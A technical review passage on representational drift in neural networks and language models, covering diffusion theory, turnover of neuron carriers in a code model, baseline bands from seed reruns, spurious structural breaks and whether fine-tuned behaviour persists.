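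The two kinds of movement are linked. In this network, an example gives no push along the floor when the weights are exactly on it. A push appears only when they are slightly off it, in proportion to the distance ρ. The average squared step along the floor is therefore proportional to η²V. Since V is itself proportional to η, the drift rate scales as η³, and halving the learning rate makes the drift per step eight times slower. For n random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, the diffusion rate of a representation is

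D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ)

The average squared angle through which a representation has turned grows by 2D per step. With a learning rate of 0.005, a penalty of 0.04 and ten inputs, values that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also use in simulations, D is about 2 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, a representation would typically take more than 200 billion steps to turn by one radian (57 degrees), so the mechanism, though real, is far too slow to matter at these settings.

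Drift can be faster under other conditions. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows that the rate scales as η² if the noise still has a component along the floor when the weights are exactly on it. Pashakhanloo also traces much of the noise to parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. Even after a network has learned to suppress an irrelevant feature, examples that mix it with relevant ones still change the weights slightly. In four types of linear network, drift sped up as the irrelevant part of the data became more variable or gained dimensions.

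Performance stays the same only because the layers change together. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which the output weights were frozen while the hidden weights drifted without a learning signal, and performance deteriorated. With continued training, the output weights kept realigning and the error stayed low. The same random drift can therefore make a network forget an old task once it stops receiving any training signal for that task.

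### Drift with a preferred direction

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov treat movement along the valley floor as a pure random walk that favors no solution over another. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, consider valleys that are steeper in some places than others. Their example is the loss L = (xy)², which is zero everywhere on the x-axis. The valley around that axis becomes flatter as x approaches zero.

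Suppose noise moves the weights from (10, 0) to (10, 0.01). The downhill direction there is (−0.002, −2), which points almost entirely back towards the floor but also slightly reduces x. If the noise had moved y to −0.01 instead, the y component would have changed sign, but the x component would still have been −0.002. The small reductions in x therefore add up, and the weights drift towards the flatter region. This is a form of implicit regularisation, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training process rather than the stated loss.

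Ratzon and colleagues trained a network with one ReLU layer to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. As training continued for much longer, fewer and fewer hidden units responded to any input, while those that remained active became more informative about the agent's position. Ratzon and colleagues describe three overlapping phases: fast learning, slow directed drift, and undirected drift in which the share of active units stays constant. In nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, which varied the task and the learning rule, fast learning was followed by slow directed drift. With noiseless gradient descent, the network did not change after it converged.

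Directed drift is hard to classify under the working definition of structural change. The number of active units falls and stays down while the loss remains flat, so someone who describes a mechanism by its active units could reasonably call the change structural. But it can happen without a new task or new data, and the network may not have reorganised at any particular moment.

### What changes in non-linear networks

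Non-linear activations change the shape of the valley floor. A ReLU usually prevents the hidden representation from rotating freely, so drift has to follow other routes, and a unit can end up outputting zero for every input. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect their distinction between bounded and unbounded movement to still apply, because a loss is still approximately quadratic near its minimum. But the shape of the floor and the noise that drives the drift would have to be worked out for each problem, which they leave to later work.

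*The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* examines drift in image-recognition networks under several kinds of injected noise. Randomly switching off whole units during training produced drift that closely resembled the drift recorded in the visual cortex of mice.

Real networks also learn new things while they preserve old ones. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence and mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks, a method called replay. Accuracy on almost every task stayed at or above 95%. But the correlation between the network's original activity on an early task and its later activity on the same task fell steadily, to 0.59 at the greatest separation. An image classifier trained with replay also drifted, especially in its later layers.

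Si and Qin then added a penalty that held the classifier's representation of its first task in place. Accuracy on that task stayed stable, but the network became worse at learning new ones. This suggests that continued learning requires some drift, although the penalty may have hindered learning for other reasons. A different method, which strongly anchors the weights themselves, kept the representations almost unchanged, and the network also performed poorly on later tasks.

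### Wilam's study of a code model

The most detailed measurement of drift in a language model is in Wilam (2026), *Representational drift in a code model*. Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a programming model, during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large general dataset. He examined 35 checkpoints from between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens of training, all at a constant learning rate.

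Wilam followed 169 constructs, named parts of Python such as the keyword "for" or the function "len". For each of the model's 147,456 feedforward neurons, Wilam compared the average activation when a construct was in use with the average when the same word appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373 neurons) are the construct's carriers.

Any such list of carriers depends partly on the choice of test prompts. Wilam therefore generated the full set of prompts twice, with the same core pieces of code in different surroundings, and ran both versions on each checkpoint. The two lists typically overlapped by 84%. The remaining 16% is measurement noise, because the weights were identical. Only turnover beyond this level counts as a change between checkpoints.

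Behaviour settled first. For 16 constructs, Wilam measured the loss at the positions where grammar determines or strongly constrains what comes next. After 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, the loss stayed flat in 20 of 24 series and rose in the other four. The result depends somewhat on the threshold, since 14 of the 24 rose under the strictest setting.

**Reliance on the carriers kept growing.** Wilam removed each construct's current carriers and compared the damage with that from removing an equally large random set. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats (natural-logarithm units) at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats means dividing the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. The early increase is more convincing than the later one, because the 95% intervals for the last two figures overlap heavily (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70). At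 each of those two points, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for eight of the 16 constructs.

The set of carriers for each of the 169 constructs was still changing at the last checkpoint. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% of the set at 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training, which is still about twice the noise.

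The neurons that carried a construct early in training also lost their special role. Only 14% of the neurons that carried a construct at 84 billion tokens still carried it at the end of training. Removing the old set from the final model did 0.14 nats more damage than removing a random set, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish the two. The comparison covered only 14 constructs, so the old set could still have a modest role. The evidence is stronger that removing the old set did less damage than removing the current one, by 0.28 nats. Yet a linear probe could identify the constructs from the model's activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

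### Could the study have missed a settling point?

Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, and an early version of the analysis seemed to confirm this for twelve constructs, all at the same late checkpoint. This was an artefact, because turnover looks smaller between checkpoints that are close together, and only close ones were available for comparison near the end of training. Wilam corrected the test after seeing the data, so the final result did not come from the test fixed in advance.

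Wilam tested the corrected rule by inserting artificial settling points into the measured series. The rule detected at least 99% of abrupt settling points at every position tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and reported none in 338 series without an inserted point. It also detected at least 99% of gradual settling points up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. The carriers could therefore have begun to settle gradually late in training without the study detecting it.

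### Returning neurons and a confined walk

Neurons that left a carrier set often returned to it. Of about 18 million departures, 57% ended in a return to the same set at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for matched neurons that were also outside the set at that moment. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response had fallen by more than the measurement noise, so most departures were not due to neurons fluctuating around the 5% cut-off.

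The set as a whole never reassembled, so the change still counts as drift under a definition that excludes changes which revert. For 167 of the 169 constructs, every checkpoint's set was most similar to that of an adjacent checkpoint. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training keeps drawing a different sample.

The weights themselves moved in a similarly restricted way. OpenCoder's learning rate was 0.0003, and optimisers of the common Adam family move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A thousand steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.3. If the steps were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the typical movement would be

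0.0003 × √1,000 ≈ 0.0095

Wilam found that the weights in layer 12, the only layer examined, moved 0.51 to 0.67 of the predicted distance, or about 0.005 to 0.006 per weight. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio of measured to predicted distance fell from 0.65 early in training to 0.30 late. Successive steps therefore increasingly cancelled each other, as they would if the weights were wandering within a shrinking region. The fall in the ratio is better evidence than its level, because the prediction assumes an Adam-family optimiser and the published model's optimiser is unspecified.

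The weights of the carriers, the neurons that mattered for a construct, moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. The difference was at most 1.4%, so a search for unusual movement could not have identified the carriers.

### How well the theory fits

Free diffusion explains why the weights keep moving after the loss has stopped falling, but it predicts a steady rate at a constant learning rate, whereas the turnover of carriers slowed throughout. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model also predicts slower drift for frequent inputs, which agrees with experiments on familiar smells in mice. Wilam found no such relation for common Python constructs. But Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived their result for a small linear network with a fixed task, so Wilam's finding is evidence against extending it to OpenCoder, not against the derivation itself.

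Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves among them within limits. This fits the returning neurons and the stable probe results, but Wilam developed it after seeing the data. The model was still improving elsewhere, so new learning may also push some carriers out, but the evidence for this is weak. The obvious test is to change only the learning rate. In a later branch of OpenCoder with a falling learning rate, turnover slowed for all 169 constructs, but the developers changed the mix of training data at the same time.

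The study covers one training run of one model, using synthetic Python prompts, and its conclusions about behaviour are based on only 16 constructs. Its duplicate batteries measure noise in the prompts, not differences between seeds. The study also starts after the carriers had formed.

### Why other studies find stable neurons

Several studies seem to contradict Wilam. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that 1 to 5% of neurons are "universal", meaning they respond to the same inputs as neurons in models trained from other seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked such neurons in five small models across checkpoints 100,000 steps apart. More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, rising to more than 90% in the last layers.

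Only about 5% of the neurons in Nandan and colleagues' models qualified as universal, and choosing neurons that appear in several independent models probably favours those with stable roles. A neuron could also stay universal without doing the same job, if its responses changed and it matched a different neuron in the other model.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that the same circuit both persisted and changed during training. They studied how models match the verb to its subject in phrases like "the keys to the cabinet are", using one Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten smaller ones with different seeds. The larger model reached 99% accuracy by step 2,000 and finished at 95%. At first, two attention heads carried information to the verb about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a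 third head in an earlier layer had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The neurons that detected whether the subject was singular or plural were much more stable. In the larger model, a set of 21 was enough to pass Yao and colleagues' test at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. Many of the circuit's neurons stayed relevant while the head they worked with changed. Whether the circuit appeared stable or reorganised would therefore have depended on whether one tracked its neurons or its heads.

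A stable core like this can exist inside a changing carrier set. If 20 neurons never left one of Wilam's sets of 7,373, they would be only 0.3% of it, and the rest could turn over completely. Wilam's narrower sets didn't settle either, but 20 neurons would be less than 3% of even the smallest, which had 744. The methods also differ in that Yao and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the verb and kept only as many as they needed, while Wilam chose them by how strongly they responded.

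Stability also depends on the type of model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, tracked the 1% of neurons that contributed most to recalling facts. In OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all its weights for every token, the overlap between these sets at consecutive checkpoints peaked at 10.2% and fell to 4.9%. Overlap here is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so 10.2% means that about 19% of each set was shared. In OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts, the overlap reached 44.2%. The checkpoints appear to be further apart later in training, which may explain part of OLMo's decline, and the two models learned from somewhat different data. But the difference in overlap is large enough that Wilam's turnover rates may not apply to models built from experts.

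Stability is easier to find at a coarser level. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes a small Pythia model in which one head began copying a name into the answer after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The steps of the algorithm stayed the same throughout, and circuits in larger models generally kept more of the same components. Wilam also cites Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), who found that learned features, which can be spread over many neurons, consolidate during pretraining.

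Whether OpenCoder drifted or changed structurally therefore depends on the level of description. A list of the neurons responsible for a "for" loop at 84 billion tokens would be badly out of date by the end of training, but it would still be correct to say that the model represents such loops in a readable form.

Permanence by itself is not evidence of structural change, because both random and directed drift can produce lasting change. A random walk in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to return to its starting point, and directed drift moves steadily away from it. *Stability through plasticity* adds that random drift can make the representations of different memories less alike, an effect researchers have often attributed to learning. Between 84 billion tokens and the final OpenCoder model, about 86% of a construct's carriers were replaced, and Wilam's record gives no reason to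 expect the old set to return with more training. Drift alone can produce a cumulative change of this size.

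## Measuring how much change is ordinary

Any two checkpoints differ, and so do any two runs of the same training procedure. A measured difference is therefore evidence of structural change only if it is larger than what chance usually produces. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 29 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared a map of its internal activity before and after. About 300 of the map's 10,000 connections changed, but when they repeated the training with other seeds, the trained models differed from one another by about 180 connections.

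Researchers can systematically compare a change with ordinary variation by using a baseline band, which is the spread of a measurement across runs or repeated readings that differ only in chance factors. They have to obtain the band with the same measurement they use for the change.

### Three sources of chance variation

Training varies from run to run. The seed determines the order of the examples and, for a LoRA adapter, its initial weights. Fixing the seed doesn't completely remove the variation. When Chen and colleagues trained a model twice with the same seed on the same machine, the two runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged, presumably because of rounding.

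The choice of evaluation questions also adds variation, because a benchmark contains a limited number of them and a different selection would give a slightly different score. Results from interpretability tools vary too, because many tools depend on a sample of prompts and some are themselves networks that researchers train from a random start.

Each source of variation has to be measured with its own kind of repetition. Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but not the differences between training runs, and repeated analyses of one checkpoint don't show how a second training run would have turned out.

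While fine-tuning a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) spent several weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes. Then they retrained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that, and they discarded five conclusions.

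They describe the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, so the ratio is closer to 2.5. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even the lower end is above 1.7.

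The variation in scores also looks more like an occasional failure than steady jitter. In the low run, the score on logic questions was 35.6%, compared with about 55% in the other two runs, and 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt had asked for, compared with 10% and 3%. A researcher who had trained only that model might have concluded that the recipe damages logical reasoning.

To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability, using a test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

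n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points requires about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford either. One comparison between recipes did survive, a difference of 6.9 points. That is smaller than the range between seeds, but it came from 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008), and averages over many runs vary much less than single runs do.

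Other measurements barely changed across the same three seeds. The models reasoned in Greek every time, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. The length is better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek was at its maximum. A baseline band is therefore specific to one measurement as well as one training procedure, so a band for accuracy can't be reused for other measurements.

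### A baseline band for internal changes

Chen and colleagues built such bands for three common kinds of further training. Each taught the model function calling, which means writing correct commands for software tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers.

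Their map relies on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries covered layers 14 and 22 and came from the original model only. For 500 passages of general text, Chen and colleagues multiplied the strength of each active feature in layer 14 by the strength of each active feature in layer 22. They averaged the largest products over the passages and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, called edges. The distance between two models is

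D = 1 − (edges in both maps) / (edges in either map)

If two maps differ in x of their 10,000 edges, the distance between them is D = 2x / (10,000 + x), so a distance of 0.06 means that they differ in about 309 edges. A trained model falls outside the band if it is further from the original than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original | Outside the band |
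|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT is clearly outside its band on two models. DPO is at the edge of its band, where a tiny shift changes the count, and more training did not consistently move it further out. GRPO is inside its band, but that band is less well controlled than the others because the runs differed in length and one used a different reward.

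The GRPO models did learn something, as their accuracy on function calling rose from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result only as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that reinforcement learning changed the behaviour and left the internals alone. Accuracy was measured on function-calling prompts, whereas the map was built from general text. When they built maps from function-calling prompts instead, even SFT no longer stood out, so those maps could not have settled the question.

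A result inside the band also can't rule out a change that all the runs share. Suppose every run replaces 170 of the original 10,000 edges, and 85 of these replacements are the same in every run while the other 85 differ. Each trained model then has 170 edges that the original lacks. It also has 170 edges that any other trained model lacks, because it gained 85 that the other didn't and kept 85 that the other lost. Both distances are 0.033, close to the figures for DPO, so the result would be inside the band even though half the replacements were the same in every run.

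Such consistency could be a real effect of training, or some edges may have only just made the top 10,000 in the original model's map, so that almost any disturbance would push them out. The band does not distinguish these explanations. It also does not show that two models are equivalent, which would require a margin fixed in advance, as in Zhou's relearning experiment.

A separate mistake is to skip the comparison with the original model. In the map of a GRPO model, the most connected 1% of active features in layer 22 received 42.9% of the total connection weight, compared with 42.7% in the original model. The GRPO figure was far higher than in randomly shuffled maps, so someone who examined only that model could have mistaken this concentration for a signature of reinforcement learning.

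Even the SFT result shows only that different features now tend to be active together, not that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues ran a causal test of that stronger claim, obtained mixed results, and do not assert it.

### How much a few runs can prove

At 29 steps, the distance from the original model was 0.057 to 0.062 for four SFT models and 0.032 to 0.036 for four DPO models. The gap between the two ranges is about five times as wide as either range. A permutation test measures how unlikely this separation would be by chance, without assuming any particular distribution of distances.

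Suppose the type of training made no difference. The eight distances would then be eight draws from the same source, and every way of labelling four of them "SFT" would be equally likely. The number of ways is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

The four largest distances all carry the label "SFT" in only one of the 70 possible labelings, and the four smallest do in only one other. The probability of complete separation in either direction is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. With three runs of each type it would be 2/20 = 0.1, so the test could not reach the usual 5% level however wide the gap.

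Chen and colleagues decided to calculate the 1/35 only after seeing the data. The two procedures also differed in dropout and by a factor of ten in learning rate, so the test compares the procedures as a whole and does not isolate the effect of preference training.

Comparing the original model with k reruns gives weaker evidence than comparing two groups. If there is no real effect, the original is one more run, so there are k + 1 interchangeable models. A model is the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. Two models can't both be the odd one out, because each would have to be further from any third model G than the other is. Since the models are interchangeable, the chance that the original is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

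Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect. The SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but that figure can't be converted into a small probability, because the six distances behind it all involve the same four runs. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later completed 20 SFT runs, and all of them were outside the band, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21.

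Treating the original as one more run is debatable, since every other model started from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't rely on the p-value alone. The size of the SFT effect and its replication on a second model are probably more convincing than the p-value of 1/21.

### When the tool is unstable

Chen and colleagues withdrew an early conclusion that the effect of DPO grew with training after they rebuilt all their maps on one type of graphics processor. With the original maps, some of which were built on different types, none of four runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and all four did at 60. With the rebuilt maps, the counts were three, one and three.

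Changing the processor moved the original model's map by 0.037 with no change to its weights, which is as large as the distance between two reruns. This suggests that much of the DPO and GRPO bands reflects how easily tiny disturbances reorder nearly tied edges. That would also explain why DPO's distance from the original hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps.

Training a new sparse autoencoder for each analysis adds another kind of instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared in almost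 all of them, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features of different dictionaries also occupied much the same region of the activation space, but training divided up that region differently for each dictionary.

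A researcher who trains a separate dictionary for each of two checkpoints could therefore report that a quarter of the features had vanished when the network had not changed. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using one dictionary for both checkpoints. They also repeated the analysis with random directions in place of the trained features, and SFT stood out just as clearly, although they tried only one random set. They therefore needed the trained dictionary only to describe which features had changed.

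Thresholds can make a tool look even less stable than it is. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known true features. At a standard threshold, 55% of the features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered" across three seeds. The average similarity, which uses no threshold, moved by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1. They have not tested real language models, but the 90% threshold in He and colleagues' circuit counts raised the same problem.

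Circuits are even less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models whose weights stayed fixed. For each task, they ran the search on 100 bootstrap resamples, which are datasets of the same size as the original, made by drawing examples from it at random with repeats allowed. When they compared pairs of the resulting circuits, on average 56% of the edges in at least one circuit were in both, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

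Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In one task, two choices of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges with only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for part of this low overlap, since a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 28-edge one by more than 0.36. In another task, circuits of six and nine edges shared a single edge (0.071). Both of those circuits were also poor explanations of the full model, giving different answers from it on about 70 to 80% of inputs.

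Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. If a method's circuits overlap by only 0.56 on a single checkpoint, an overlap of 0.56 between two checkpoints is no evidence of change. Wilam's duplicate sets of prompts provided the same kind of baseline for OpenCoder.

### Drift can look like a sudden break

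Researchers who follow one run over time also face the problem that successive checkpoints are not independent. Each starts where the previous one ended, so chance movements accumulate.

Suppose a measurement does nothing but drift. At each of 100 checkpoints it moves up or down by one unit at random, and nothing special happens halfway. An analyst then compares the average of the first 50 readings with the average of the last 50. A step at the very beginning raises or lowers both averages equally, so it adds nothing to the difference. A step in the middle shifts the second average by its full amount and the first hardly at all. The weight of a step therefore rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 in the middle, then falls back to 0 at the end. The squares of these weights average 1/3, which gives a typical difference of

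√(100 × 1/3) ≈ 5.8

A standard test that assumes independent readings badly underestimates this. Within each half, the readings have a standard deviation of about √(50/6) ≈ 2.9, so the test puts the standard error of the difference at

2.9 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.58

The typical difference is ten times the calculated standard error, so the analyst would confidently report a break that never happened. More checkpoints make the mistake worse. In a walk of 10,000 steps, the typical difference grows to 58 while the calculated standard error stays at 0.58.

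An analyst who looks for a break in a series of accumulated random steps can find one near the middle even though there is none. Econometricians call this the spurious-break problem. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed it in *Spurious Break*, and Bai (1998) proved it mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break*.

A rough calculation shows why the best-fitting dividing point in a random walk tends to fall near the middle. The averages before and after a dividing point differ by the same typical amount wherever that point is. But using two averages instead of one improves the fit in proportion to λ(1 − λ) times the square of that difference, where λ is the share of readings before the dividing point, and λ(1 − λ) is largest when λ is one half. A reorganisation that seems to have happened halfway through the recorded checkpoints therefore deserves extra suspicion.

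Looking at a graph does not protect against seeing breaks that aren't there. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, found that a standard statistical criterion for choosing the number of breaks selects far too many in a random walk that has none. They regard the criterion as a stand-in for what someone might infer by eye. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that the usual methods assume errors do not accumulate as they do in a random walk, although specialised methods exist for some cases. They also explain that a test for a break at an unknown date must account for the analyst picking the largest of many possible differences.

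One solution is to include drift in the model of what is ordinary. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, describe each reading y and the underlying level μ as

y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + η_t + δ_t

Here ε is measurement noise, which may carry over from one reading to the next, η is a small random step of drift, and δ is a jump, which is zero at almost all times. Their algorithm adds a jump only when doing so improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty, so the estimated level has to move by much more than a typical drift step. They tested it on about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where abrupt changes mark new layers of rock. It divided the data much more plausibly than a standard method, which reported far too many layers.

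The method has two drawbacks for neural networks. It treats drift as a free random walk, but the weights in OpenCoder increasingly moved as if confined to a region. It also detects only abrupt changes, so it would classify a slow but complete reorganisation as drift. Control runs that start from the same checkpoint and train for equally long without the suspected cause, such as a new dataset, provide a more direct baseline.

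The control run has to be as long as the run being tested. Free drift typically covers about 3.2 times as much distance in 10,000 steps as in 1,000, so a band from a short control run would be too narrow for a longer run. Drift alone also makes neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' score Δ, which contrasts "before" and "after" checkpoints, will usually be positive even when the network has only drifted.

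### When there is only one run

Training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to repeat it 20 times, and outsiders usually see at most one checkpoint per stage. Chen and colleagues examined such a case, the public Tulu-3 models based on Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning moved the map by 0.33, and DPO moved it another 0.20. Two versions of the final reinforcement-learning stage each moved it by less than 0.1 and ended about 0.1 apart. This pattern agrees with the smaller experiments, but a single pair of runs can't give a p-value below 1/3, and these two runs also used different algorithms. Chen and colleagues call the result a consistency check.

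Borrowing a range of ordinary change from another model or training recipe is risky. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a small adapter with DPO on 398 pairs of answers, whereas Tulu-3's developers updated all the weights on 271,000 pairs, so a range measured on the smaller runs may be much too narrow or too wide for Tulu-3. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe applying their 7.7-point range to other model families as an assumption.

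A developer can still repeat the last part of training. If the suspected change occurred during fine-tuning, several short runs from the checkpoint just before it, each with a different seed, will produce a band for that stage. Fine-tuning often takes little enough compute for this, and each of Chen and colleagues' SFT runs took only 29 steps. This band leaves out any variation from pretraining, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a model pretrained with another seed would have responded the same way.

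Outsiders with a single pair of checkpoints can measure how much their tools' results vary by resampling the prompts and repeating the analysis on each checkpoint. They can also choose measures that have been stable across seeds in comparable models, and decide which measure and date to test before looking at the results. If earlier checkpoints are available, they can use them to roughly estimate the network's usual rate of drift.

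The lack of reruns matters more for some questions than for others. An old safety evaluation may no longer apply to a particular model if that model has changed in a relevant way. Repeated measurements of the two checkpoints can show whether it has, even if the change arose by chance. Researchers need more than one training run to attribute the change to the new training data or to expect it in the next model that receives the same data.

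## Whether new behaviour persists

A change that exceeds ordinary variation may still be narrow, unreliable or short-lived. A model might show a new behaviour only for one exact prompt, only in mathematics, only once in fifty attempts or only until its next round of training. A behaviour can be limited in one of these ways but not another, so each needs to be measured separately.

### Four axes of persistence

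In the table, the "rate" is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Each test also needs the same measurement on the original model.

| Axis | Test | Measured quantity | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask each question in many new ways | Rate for each wording, and the spread between wordings | A response tied to one string of text |
| Context | Change the subject, the format and the standing instructions | Rate in each new context, compared with the original one | A habit tied to the training domain |
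| Repeated sampling | Draw many answers to each prompt | Rate, with its 95% interval | A chance draw |
| Further training | Train on unrelated data, alongside a control model | Fall in the rate, minus the control's fall | A change that the next updates erase |

Variation from sampling is easy to confuse with variation from the wording of prompts. If a behaviour is absent from n independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 5% for 60 answers. But three answers to each of 20 prompts count as 60 independent answers only if the wording makes no difference. If the wording matters, drawing more answers to the same 20 prompts won't do much to rule the behaviour out.

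Behaviour often fails to carry over to new contexts, as de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. On other subjects, such as gift advice, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. Transfer to new subjects therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a general policy or something else.

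### Surviving further training

Two models can perform equally well when training ends and react very differently to more of it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each through a LoRA adapter, on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions, the first had fallen to 86.0% while the second stood at 94.8%. The extra loss is the difference between the two falls:

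(95.4 − 86.0) − (94.6 − 94.8) = 9.6 points

The 95% interval for the extra loss is 6.9 to 12.4 points. A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems. The effect had the same direction in every repeat, but its size varied. Under a harsher test, with 20 updates at three times the learning rate, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, and none of the measurements Sheikh had taken beforehand predicted it.

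Sheikh attributes the result to the LoRA adapter, though no causal test has confirmed this. The adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix, so a change in one has more effect when the other is large. Repetition had made both larger, and later updates moved the weights 1.6 times as far. (The rescaled unit in the earlier worked example learned faster for the same reason.) When Sheikh merged the adapter into the original weights and started a new one, the everyday instructions did not harm the model, but it still lost 9.4 points more in the harsher test than the copy that had seen each solution once. Whether new behaviour persists therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

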